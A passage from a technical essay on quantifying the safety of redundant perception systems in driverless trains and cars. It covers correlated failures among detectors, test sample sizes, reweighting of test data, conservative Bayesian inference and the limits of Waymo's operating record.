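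correct report: rate (1 − p) × λ
miss: rate p × λ

Whichever transition happens first decides the outcome. The miss comes first with probability pλ / (pλ + (1 − p)λ), which is just p. The CSL query for the module is

P=? [ F fin ]

where *fin* marks the states in which the module has finished a processing cycle without raising an error flag, although its channels disagreed or gave the same wrong answer. The model checker adds up this probability over all the states in which an obstacle or degraded data has just arrived. It leaves the two miss rates as symbols, so its answer is a formula into which engineers can later put measured values.

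In the worked example the answer is the product of the two miss rates, because sensor and voter faults turned out to play no significant role. (The paper also gives a range of 0.0016 to 0.005 for channel miss rates between 2% and 10%. The product would run from 0.0004 to 0.01.) The speeds cancel out because the query has no time limit, so a discrete-time chain and PCTL would give the same result. The rate does matter in a query with a time limit. If hazards occur at 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, then for one year of continuous running

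P=? [ F≤8760 hazard ] = 1 − e^(−3.4×10⁻¹⁰ × 8760) ≈ 3×10⁻⁶

The model cannot show that the channels fail independently, because it draws a separate random fault for each one. Independence is an input.

### How few misses the modules may share

Suppose that a share β of one module's misses have a cause that defeats all three modules, such as low sun behind a person in dark clothes. The hazard rate is then approximately

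(2/24) × ( β × 0.0016 + 0.0016³ )

This reaches 10⁻⁷ when β is 0.00075, so the system exceeds its limit if the modules share more than about one in 1,300 of their misses. If they share 1%, the hazard rate is 1.3×10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit, and the second term in the brackets, which contains the whole benefit of multiplying the miss rates, is too small to matter.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather, the most obvious shared cause of missed detections. They expect a camera to detect dense fog or a sandstorm from images without discernible shapes and to raise a fault, which stops the train. But a light mist that hides a grey object and leaves the rails visible might not trigger the fault.

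### Why separately built detectors fail together

Redundancy works well against worn-out parts, because two power supplies seldom fail at the same time. A design error, however, is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the value of redundant software depends on how far design faults cause independent failures. Gleirscher and colleagues themselves note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults.

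In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why programs written by separate teams need not fail independently. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed program fails on input x. Hard inputs have a high θ and easy ones a low θ. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ]. Two separately developed programs both fail with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. For any realistic mix of inputs, the joint failure rate is therefore higher than the product, even if the teams never communicate. In the extreme case, every channel fails on the same 4% of scenes and none fails on the rest, so the joint miss rate is 4% whether there are two channels or six.

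A milder case is nearly as damaging. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are hard and each channel misses half of them. Each channel misses about 3.5% of the others, which keeps its overall miss rate at 4%. Two channels then miss 0.37% of obstacles together, little more than twice the 0.16% for independent channels. But all six miss together with probability 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or 1.6×10⁻⁴, which is 38,000 times the figure for independent channels. The hazard rate is 1.3×10⁻⁵ per hour, 130 times the target, yet a test of one module could easily overlook the dependence that causes it.

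Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative if the scenes that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and the pair then does better than independent programs would. This is the best argument for combining a neural network with conventional image processing. However, the train has three channels of each kind. Suppose that each kind has its own hard 1% of scenes, as in the last example, and that the two sets are independent. Three channels of the same kind then miss together with probability 0.0013, and all six with probability 0.0013², or 1.7×10⁻⁶. The resulting hazard rate of 1.4×10⁻⁷ per hour is still slightly too high.

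### Evidence from programs and networks

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together. The versions were individually very reliable on a million random inputs, but more than one version failed on 1,255 of them, substantially more than independence predicts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) confirmed this in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The lesson, according to a lecture at the University of Washington, is that extra versions bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

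The high cost of N-version programming long limited it to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). However, versions from the same model are not necessarily independent, and may well share more errors than versions from separate teams.

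Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured how often pairs of small neural networks misclassify the same image in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…* (2021). On handwritten letters, the correlation between two networks' errors was 0.71 when they were trained on the same images and 0.58 when they were trained on separate ones. On small colour photographs, it was between 0.65 and 0.74. Changing the networks' structure or starting weights made almost no difference.

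Five networks that classify handwritten letters were each wrong on about 9% of the images, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about six images in a million. Some handwritten letters are ambiguous to anyone, so redundancy cannot help with those. When Gottschalk and colleagues penalised shared errors during training, the correlation between the networks' errors fell below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

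Different views helped more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. Each network was wrong in 18% to 30% of cases, and all five were wrong together in about 3%, compared with the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary, but they show how far a realistic correlation could be from what the train needs. The table covers six channels with an average miss rate of 4% and assumes that miss rates follow a beta distribution, as in the emergency-braking case (the beta-binomial model).

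| Correlation between any two channels | Chance that all six miss | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1×10⁻⁹ | 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 5.3×10⁻⁸ | 4.4×10⁻⁹ |
| 0.03 | 7.9×10⁻⁷ | 6.6×10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 3.9×10⁻⁶ | 3.3×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.25 | 9.3×10⁻⁴ | 7.8×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.6 | 1.2×10⁻² | 9.9×10⁻⁴ |

The design tolerates a little correlation, up to about 0.03 in this model. At a correlation of 0.6, three modules with six channels have a higher hazard rate than Gleirscher and colleagues calculate for a single module. The results also depend on the choice of model. In the earlier example with 1% hard obstacles, the correlation between two channels is only 0.056, yet all six miss together nearly 30 times as often as the beta-binomial model predicts for that correlation. Measuring pairs of channels is therefore not enough to determine how often all six fail together.

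### Collecting every kind of obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues propose two statistical tests to support their argument. One is meant to show that a channel has not overlooked any type of obstacle. It adapts the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a set. For ten equally common pictures the average is 29. In general, if picture i has probability pᵢ, the average number is

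E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [ 1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₗx)) ] dx

The "pictures" here are classes of images that the network recognises as obstacles. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. For the conventional channel, a class contains the images that take the same path through the program. Testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared, and repeat this many times. They suppose that there is one more type of obstacle, with probability pᵤ, that the network does not recognise, and calculate how many more images they would need to draw to find an example. If they draw that many and find none, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the network's classes are complete.

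Gleirscher and colleagues present this as more promising than counting misses, which takes too many samples when misses are rare. But the known classes do not help to find the unknown one. If the unknown class has probability pᵤ, the chance that none of n random images belongs to it is (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ, however many other classes there are. Ruling out a class with a probability of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 images, as in the 3/p rule.

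The test also conflicts with the worked example. If a channel misses 4% of obstacles, the set of obstacles it fails to recognise has, by definition, a probability of 4%. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them appears within 74 images, so the channel assumed in the calculation would fail the completeness test almost at once.

The classes may still be useful for judging the test images. A thousand correct answers are weaker evidence if all the images fall into three of a network's fifty classes. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) make this argument in a longer follow-up report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They find the classes by analysing the network's layers, then use these classes in a new test that estimates the remaining error probability and its upper confidence limit. They consider this analysis essential for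 justifying that the tests have covered the network's neurons and the connections between its layers.

An upper limit on the miss rate is better than a bare 4%, but it addresses a less important uncertainty than whether the channels are independent. If the limit for every channel were 5%, the calculated hazard rate would rise only to 1.3×10⁻⁹. The follow-up report keeps the three-module design and still relies on independent channels to meet the target.

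### Different pixels, same mistakes

The other test is meant to show that the two channels in a module are independent. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's answer and marks them in a pattern of ones and zeros. A chi-square test then compares the observed combinations of patterns with those expected if the patterns were unrelated. If the test finds a dependence, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply the miss rates.

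That conclusion usually does not follow, because whether a channel misses the obstacle depends on more than its pattern of essential pixels. One channel may rely on the outline of a person and the other on the colour of clothing. Their essential pixels differ, but both can fail when a person in a grey coat stands on grey ballast. The scene causes the shared failure, and comparing the channels' explanations can fail to reveal it.

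The test can also err in the opposite direction. Two good detectors looking at the same car on the track should both rely on the pixels that show the car. Their explanations will be strongly related, so the test would reject the pair because both detectors correctly detected the car.

A chi-square test would also be difficult to apply in practice, because it needs several examples per cell. Even an image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, so almost every combination would occur once or never. Gleirscher and colleagues do not explain how they would group the patterns, and they report no results from either test.

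Testing the misses themselves would be more direct. The table then has only four cells: both channels detect the obstacle, both miss it, only the first misses it, or only the second misses it. Gottschalk and colleagues ran such tests on their pairs of networks, and every test rejected independence.

A test that did not reject independence would still be weak evidence for it. Suppose that testers have 10,000 obstacle images and each channel misses 4% of them. If the misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 16, and at the usual 5% significance level the test detects a positive dependence only if there are about 24 or more. If the true correlation is 0.01, the expected number is 20, and the test fails to detect the dependence about five times out of six. With fewer images it would fail even more often, which would make the design look better.

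The testers can instead calculate an upper limit for the joint miss rate. With 16 joint misses in 10,000 images, they can say with 95% confidence that the module misses at most 0.24% of obstacles. The limit holds for any dependence between the two channels, provided that the images are independent samples.

### Redundant sensors in cars

The same multiplication appears in arguments about cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driving-technology company Mobileye, sets a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour from sensing mistakes. Testing this directly would take more than 10⁹ hours, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. The proposed car has three subsystems based on different technologies, and it treats a situation as dangerous if at least two subsystems classify it that way.

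The paper does not require full independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems

P( both fail ) ≤ c × P( one fails ) × P( the other fails )

for some constant c. The majority can be wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the whole system does so with probability at most 3cp². Adding the same bound for false alarms gives 6cp². With c = 1, a p of about 10⁻⁵ is enough for a target of 10⁻⁹. Testers then need on the order of 10⁵ examples for each subsystem instead of 10⁹.

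The difficulty is that the paper gives no measured value for c. When failures are rare, c is roughly the correlation divided by p. If p is 10⁻⁵, a correlation of only 0.01 makes c about 1,000 and raises the bound to 6×10⁻⁷, which is 600 times the target.

The paper argues for a small c on physical grounds. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object where lidar reports one that does not exist. These differences support a small c better than using six cameras would, and the experiment with different viewing angles also suggests that varied inputs help. This evidence makes a low correlation plausible but does not show that it is below 0.01.

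Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, calculated how much test driving the correlation adds. Their system also has three sensors and a majority vote, with a target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. They start from an uninformative prior and require a 95% probability that the system meets the target, with no errors in any of the tests.

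| Correlation between sensors | Test driving for an individual sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The 40 hours make the argument attractive, but it is fragile. In the next row, Berk and colleagues consider three sensors that each have exactly 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. A correlation of 0.00001 raises the system's error rate by a factor of about seven million. Each sensor takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds, so the chance of an error in any one measurement is about 1.4×10⁻¹². When one sensor errs, the chance that a second errs at the same moment is also about 1.4×10⁻¹² if the sensors are independent, but 10⁻⁵ with the correlation.

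The 40-hour figure also depends on the measurement interval. If errors last for a second instead of a single measurement, independent errors overlap far more often. The 40-hour test supports a rate of 0.05 errors per hour for each sensor. At that rate, three sensors with one-second errors would produce about 4×10⁻⁶ joint errors per hour, or 40 times the limit. Berk and colleagues account for lasting errors when they analyze a single sensor, but calculate the majority vote one measurement at a time.

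### Which joint miss rates can be tested

Berk and colleagues point out that redundancy shifts the problem to proving that the correlation is low, and expect this to need more testing. Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose that two subsystems together may miss an obstacle with probability at most q. If each has a miss rate of √q, the correlation must also be no larger than about √q. An estimate of a correlation from N samples has a standard error of about 1/√N, so at 95% confidence

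1.645 / √N ≤ √q

N ≥ 2.7 / q

The direct test, which runs both subsystems on the same obstacles and counts joint misses, takes almost the same number of samples: 3/q if no joint miss occurs. Proving independence therefore does not meaningfully reduce the amount of testing.

At two demands a day, the freight train's target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a joint miss rate of 1.2×10⁻⁶ per obstacle. The next table shows how many obstacles the testers need for 95% confidence if no joint miss occurs.

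| Claim | Miss rate per obstacle | Obstacles needed |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, as assumed | 0.04 | 75 |
| One module, as calculated | 0.0016 | 1,900 |
| Three modules, at the target | 1.2×10⁻⁶ | 2.5 million |
| Three modules, as calculated | 4.1×10⁻⁹ | 730 million |

A railway could test one module directly by placing a few thousand dummies, cars and branches on a closed track in varied light and weather. It would need more than 1,900 in practice, to allow for some misses. Testing all three modules together to the target would take 2.5 million obstacles, or 68 years at 100 a day. A single train in ordinary service would need more than 3,000 years to meet that many. If the testers staged 100,000 obstacles and saw no joint miss, they could claim only that the hazard rate is at most 2.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 25 times the target. Any stronger claim depends on an argument about why the modules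 differ. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of such arguments for cars, finds that the benefit of redundancy depends heavily on the particular architecture and sensors.

A comparison with human drivers would set a much lower bar. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) cites accident data from one European region in which drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions. These rates differ from detection rates because a train often cannot stop in time even for an obstacle the driver has seen. If the requirement were to avoid more than 40% of comparable staged collisions, about 30 independent trials would usually be enough to show that a system that avoids 70% meets it.

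### The cost in false stops

The voting rule that makes joint misses rare also makes false stops more frequent, because a false alarm in any one of the six channels stops the train. By Boole's inequality, the rate of false stops is at most six times the false alarm rate of one channel, and it is close to that if false alarms rarely coincide. In that case, if each channel raises a false alarm once every 100 hours, the train stops unnecessarily about every 17 hours, with nobody on board to check the track.

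To keep false stops to one in 1,000 hours, each of the six channels may raise only one false alarm in 6,000 hours. If a channel checks 20 images a second, that is one false alarm in 432 million images. In the safety calculation, the same channel may miss one obstacle in 25. Shared errors reduce the number of false stops, because six channels that mistake the same shadow for a person cause one stop, while six separate errors would cause six.

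Gottschalk and colleagues warn that a system which reacts to any single network could be impractical for this reason. A majority vote among the three modules would avoid most false stops, but an obstacle would then go unreported whenever two modules missed it:

3 × 0.0016² = 7.7×10⁻⁶

This gives 6.4×10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, more than six times the target, even if all the misses are independent. A majority vote would meet the target only if each channel missed at most about 2.5% of obstacles.

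In a car, false alarms can also be dangerous, as with SMIRK's ghost braking. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) include both false alarms and overlooked hazards in a continuous-time Markov model, and note that slowing down for a false alarm can also make the car safer. Railway signalling keeps other trains at a distance, so a freight train can brake at the first doubtful image, and false alarms mainly cause delays.

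## Test data that differ from real operation

Suppose that a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% by night. In a test set where 10% of the encounters happen at night, its miss rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

A taxi service then uses the detector and meets 30% of its pedestrians at night. Its miss rate is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.67%

A larger test does not correct for test data that differ from real operation. With 29 misses in 10,000 encounters, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.19% to 0.42%. With 2,900 misses in a million encounters, it runs from 0.28% to 0.30%. The service's true rate lies outside both intervals, so the larger test only makes the testers more certain of the wrong rate. The sample sizes in the earlier cases are valid only if the samples come from the operational distribution.

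### Correcting the mix

Testers who know how often each condition occurs in operation can correct for the difference. One way is to reweight the results they already have. Each night encounter counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times and each day encounter 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times, which brings the expected result to 0.67%. The other way is stratified sampling, in which the testers decide beforehand how many encounters to collect in each condition. They measure each miss rate separately and combine them:

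overall rate = sum over conditions of (share in operation) × (miss rate in that condition)

Both methods remove the error of 0.38 percentage points, but they differ in precision. The table assumes 10,000 encounters in total.

| Night encounters in the test | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000, reweighted afterwards | 0.13 points |
| 3,000, the same share as in operation | 0.08 points |
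| 6,500, the most precise split | 0.06 points |

Reweighting is the least precise because the result depends mainly on 1,000 night encounters. The best split has more than half of the encounters at night because most of the misses happen then. Testers can also reuse separate rates. If half of the service's pedestrian encounters later happen at night, the testers can calculate the new rate of 1.05% without another test.

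Neither method accounts for a condition that nobody listed. Suppose all the test nights were dry, the detector misses 10% of pedestrians on wet nights, and a quarter of the service's night encounters are on wet nights. The night miss rate is then 4% and the overall rate is 1.27%, but reweighting by light still gives an overall rate of 0.67%. Even if someone then adds rain to the list, reweighting can't correct the estimate until the testers collect data on wet nights.

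Random sampling from real operation includes unlisted conditions in their natural proportions. A car with a human driver and the same cameras can collect such a sample before the service starts. But the sample may be too small to include rare conditions. A condition that accounts for one encounter in 10,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from 3,000 random encounters.

### Choosing difficult frames on purpose

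Testers can also search for difficult conditions directly. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes risk-informed slice coverage. A slice is a named part of the data, such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. A language model suggests slices, and engineers review them and give each a weight. The weight rises with the severity of a miss, the frequency of the condition and the danger that good average results lead people to trust the system too much. It falls if the hazard is easy to detect. An image's score is the sum of its slices' weights, and testers examine the images with the highest scores.

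Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives, using a small version of the YOLOv8 detector. Of the 200 images with the highest scores, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a listed condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 randomly selected images.

Much of that difference follows from the definition, which counts an image only if it belongs to a slice. Because 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to no slice, a random selection would be expected to reach at most about 37%. Nearly all the images that belonged to a slice contained a miss, however Hüger selected them.

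The slices for hidden, distant and crowded pedestrians also depend on the detector's output. An image in which it detects nobody cannot be assigned to any of them, so the procedure can overlook the most serious failures. The detector's overall miss rate was 95.5% in the random selection but only 87.3% in the one meant to be harder, which is consistent with this problem. Hüger notes that the harder set has more images in which the detector reported at least one pedestrian, and warns against reading these results as unbiased miss rates. A separate detector or human annotators could assign the slices instead.

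The proposal would also require testers to publish the result for every slice and state where they had too few images to support a conclusion. Only two of the 1,000 images were taken at night. Even if the detector had made no mistake in either, the 95% upper limit on the share of night images with a miss would be 78%. The rule makes testers disclose this gap, which a single average would hide.

### Operating records and the worst prior

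Records from real operation have the right mix of conditions, but they often contain less detail than test data. A log may record that the software failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how much this missing detail matters.

Their example is a safety monitor in an autonomous car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor gives a false positive (an unnecessary intervention) with unknown probability P and a false negative (allowing a dangerous manoeuvre) with unknown probability Q. The probability that a decision is wrong is P + Q. They consider one software version and one kind of driving at a time, such as dry daytime city driving at 10 to 15 m/s.

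An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible pair of P and Q, which is very hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the monitor meets its design target". Many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after accounting for the operating record.

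Let t be the design target for P + Q, b the limit that the assessor wants to claim, and a the prior confidence that the monitor meets the target. The worst prior concentrates on just two possible monitors. It gives probability a to a good monitor that meets the target but makes the record as unlikely as possible. The remaining 1 − a goes to a bad monitor that exceeds b and makes the record as likely as possible. If L is the probability of the record for each monitor, then

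confidence = a × L(good) / ( a × L(good) + (1 − a) × L(bad) )

For n decisions without a failure, L(good) is (1 − t)ⁿ and L(bad) is (1 − b)ⁿ. Reaching 95% confidence therefore takes about

n = ln( 19 × (1 − a) / a ) / ( b − t )

The formula also applies to the pedestrian detector, with a target miss rate of 10⁻⁴ and a limit of 10⁻³. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the detector meets the target needs 830 encounters without a miss. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 3,270, the same number as in the earlier Bayesian test, because that test's two-rate prior is the worst case for this claim.

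Without any failures, the missing detail makes no difference, since there are no failures to classify. The results diverge after the first one. Salako and Muhammad set a at 90% and t at 1.09×10⁻¹⁰, and ask how many further successes the monitor needs to regain 95% confidence in the same limit. For a failure after about 9×10¹¹ successes, the answers are:

| What the assessor knows | Fall in the odds after one failure | Further successes needed |
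|---|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | by less than 1% | about 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and that P and Q are each at least 10⁻¹⁵ | by a factor of about 110,000 | about 10¹³ |
| The type, and a lower limit for P + Q only | to zero | no number is enough |

In the first row, the good monitor fails almost as often as the bad one, so one failure hardly helps tell them apart. For the second row, suppose the failure was a false negative. The assessor's stated beliefs allow a good monitor whose errors are almost all false positives, with a Q of only 10⁻¹⁵. Such a monitor would almost never produce the observed failure, while a bad monitor produces it with probability about 10⁻¹⁰. In the third row, Q could be exactly zero for a good monitor, so a single false negative permanently rules out that monitor.

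A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second without a break, would make 10¹⁰ decisions in 12 days but would need 32 years to make 10¹³. An assessor who ignores the type of failure might therefore declare the monitor safe again far too soon. If the log does not record the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest value.

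The figure of 10¹³ depends on the very low limit of 10⁻¹⁵. If evidence from similar monitors justified a limit of 10⁻¹¹ for each type of failure, the same calculation would give about 3×10¹² successes, still about 300 times as many as when the type is unknown. Better evidence about each type shortens the recovery, but it has to exist before the failure happens.

### Taking a verified model to a new environment

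Engineers may also want to move a system from a place where they have verified its safety to one where they have not. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how likely the old verification is to apply in the new place. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the perception errors in the first environment and build an interval MDP from them, as in the emergency-braking case. With confidence 1 − α, its ranges contain the true error probabilities.
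2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of a safe run that these ranges allow. Call it 1 − β.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates also lie within the ranges. Call it 1 − γ.

Together they give a nested guarantee, which is one probability inside another:

*With probability 1 − γ, the new environment is one in which a run is safe with probability at least 1 − β.*

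The inner probability describes how often runs succeed. The outer one describes how sure the engineers are that the model fits the new place.

The third step uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model allows a night-time miss rate between 1% and 3%, and the engineers start with a uniform prior. If they record 20 misses in 1,000 night encounters in a new city, the probability that the city's true miss rate is in that range is about 96%. With 40 misses, it is about 3%. Peper and colleagues do this calculation in each state of the model, for several possible readings at once.

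Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a map of 12 by 12 units. The agent knew its own position but had only a noisy estimate of the goal's position. It succeeded if it came within 2 units of the goal in time without hitting a wall. For the original environment, the model checker calculated a chance of success of at least 58%. They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of several environments, some of which added a constant offset to the estimate.

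| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Probability that the environment fits the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| Offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.0000 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The method gave zero for all ten offsets tested, so it perfectly separated the changed environments from the unchanged ones. But these changes were all larger than the radius of the goal. Peper and colleagues left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not determine whether those environments were inside or outside the model. A new city would more likely bring a moderate change, for which the experiment gives no result.

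The guarantee is also weak when real operation matches the test data. At best, it gives a 78% probability that the success rate is at least 58%, although every recorded run succeeded. Wider ranges would raise the 78% but lower the 58%, because they would also allow worse perception.

The 65% to 78% figures are medians. The method calculates a separate probability for each state, and half of the states have values below the reported one. If a low sun blinded the camera in 40% of the states, their values would fall to zero but the median would not. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a state with few data points can have a very low value even in an unchanged environment. Their theorem applies to a stricter version that uses the lowest value. A better summary might give more weight to the states that matter most for safety, which they suggest as future work.

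### Pedestrians that the annotators overlooked

As in the pedestrian test, a miss goes uncounted if the human annotators also overlooked the pedestrian. Let m be the share of pedestrians without a label. Then

true miss rate = (1 − m) × measured miss rate + m × miss rate for unlabelled pedestrians

The last term is unknown and can be anything from 0 to m. So if annotators overlook 1% of pedestrians, the test alone cannot support a limit of 0.1%, however many images it uses.

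Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how many objects annotators overlook. Experts checked 600 images from KITTI and 500 from Cityscapes, two widely used collections of street scenes. The original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure is high partly because it includes regions that the original annotators had marked as not relevant. Penquitt and colleagues then had both collections labelled again, with three rounds of searching for objects. The new labels still lacked 11.6% of the visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports 1,567 pedestrians in KITTI after checking, compared with 896 in the original labels.

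Many of the missing objects are small, hidden or in dense groups, and may not matter for braking. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators had identified with at least 80% agreement, the number missing from the original labels fell to 2.4% of the number labelled in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. These rates are still more than 20 times a miss-rate limit of 0.1%.

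Bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. By the same strict count, 5.5% of the original KITTI boxes were in the wrong place. If a detector draws the right box but it overlaps too little with a misplaced label, the test records a miss.

A second annotator may not help much, because two people are likely to overlook the same dark figure at the edge of the image, just as the freight train's detectors can miss the same objects. Using later images from the same drive is more promising. A pedestrian who is a few pixels high at 80 m is easy to recognise at 10 m, and the annotators can then trace the person back to the earlier frames. A laser scanner can help in a similar way.

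Deciding whether the safety monitor acted correctly is even harder. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct.

### After a software update

An operating record applies to the software version that produced it, so Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant updates, unless the assessor uses an extended method that allows for the change. An update can introduce new failures in situations that the old version handled well, as with the retrained pedestrian detector.

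Evidence from an earlier version may still have some value if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Several studies extend conservative Bayesian inference in this way. As a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version misses at most one pedestrian in a million, and 90% sure that the update did not increase the miss rate. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version also misses at most one pedestrian in a million.

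That is no longer enough for a 95% claim, even for a much weaker limit. The formula for the worst prior requires about 12,200 new encounters without a miss to claim a limit of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 under the zero-miss rule without the earlier evidence. For a limit of 2×10⁻⁶, the new version needs 1.2 million encounters. The old record shortens the new test only to the extent that the assessor can justify the 90%.

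### Driverless miles and a closed freeway

The largest operating records come from driverless taxis. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If a certain kind of event never occurred in those miles, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of

3.0 / 271.3 million = 1.1 per 100 million miles

at 95% confidence. The calculation treats all miles as alike and independent.

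Waymo's record combines miles from different cities and from all the software versions that have driven without a human. Only 8.6 million of the miles were driven in Atlanta, so the upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred there is 35 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cities had no appreciable snow, so the record provides no limit for driving in snow. Waymo explains that splitting the data by software version would reduce their statistical power and that it assesses each new release separately before using it.

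Comparisons with human drivers need the same kind of reweighting as the pedestrian test. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match where its cars drive in each city. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. After adjusting for location, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 90% fewer in San Francisco. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. San Francisco has a larger reduction than Phoenix in Waymo's analysis and a smaller one in the Institute's, so the result seems to depend heavily on which crashes and which human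 drivers the analysts compare.

Events on freeways in November 2026 showed that failures are not independent either. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo had paused its freeway service after similar incidents in May to improve how the cars respond to construction zones. The state said that the new incident happened despite those corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

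Suppose ten cars encounter a closure and each has a 0.001 probability of entering it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that three or more cars enter is about one in eight million. If three do enter, it is much more likely that something about the closure misled them all, since cars in one fleet generally run similar software. The natural unit of exposure is therefore the closure, rather than the mile or the car. If a fleet passes 300 different closures without entering any, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of mistaken entry is 1% per closure, whether one car passes each closure or a hundred do.

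Clustering also weakens the limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. If each cause leads to three events on average, that limit applies to the causes, and the limit for events is 3.3 per 100 million miles. Salako and Muhammad found a more extreme effect when they allowed for doubt about independence, with worst-case confidence first rising and then falling towards zero as the number of decisions without a failure grew. A dangerous system is also likely to have a long run without failures if easy conditions last long enough.

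The freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to the company, so they would not appear in crash statistics. Most failures to detect an object probably don't appear there either. The camera may detect a missed pedestrian in a later frame, another sensor may detect them, or they may never step into the road. Many crashes are also unrelated to perception. Of about 180 crashes with injuries in Waymo's record, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and the count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

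The record includes seven crashes in which a pedestrian was involved and someone was injured. Suppose that the cars met one relevant pedestrian per mile and that missed detections caused all seven. The probability of such a crash is then 2.6×10⁻⁸ per encounter, but this is the product of two unknown numbers:

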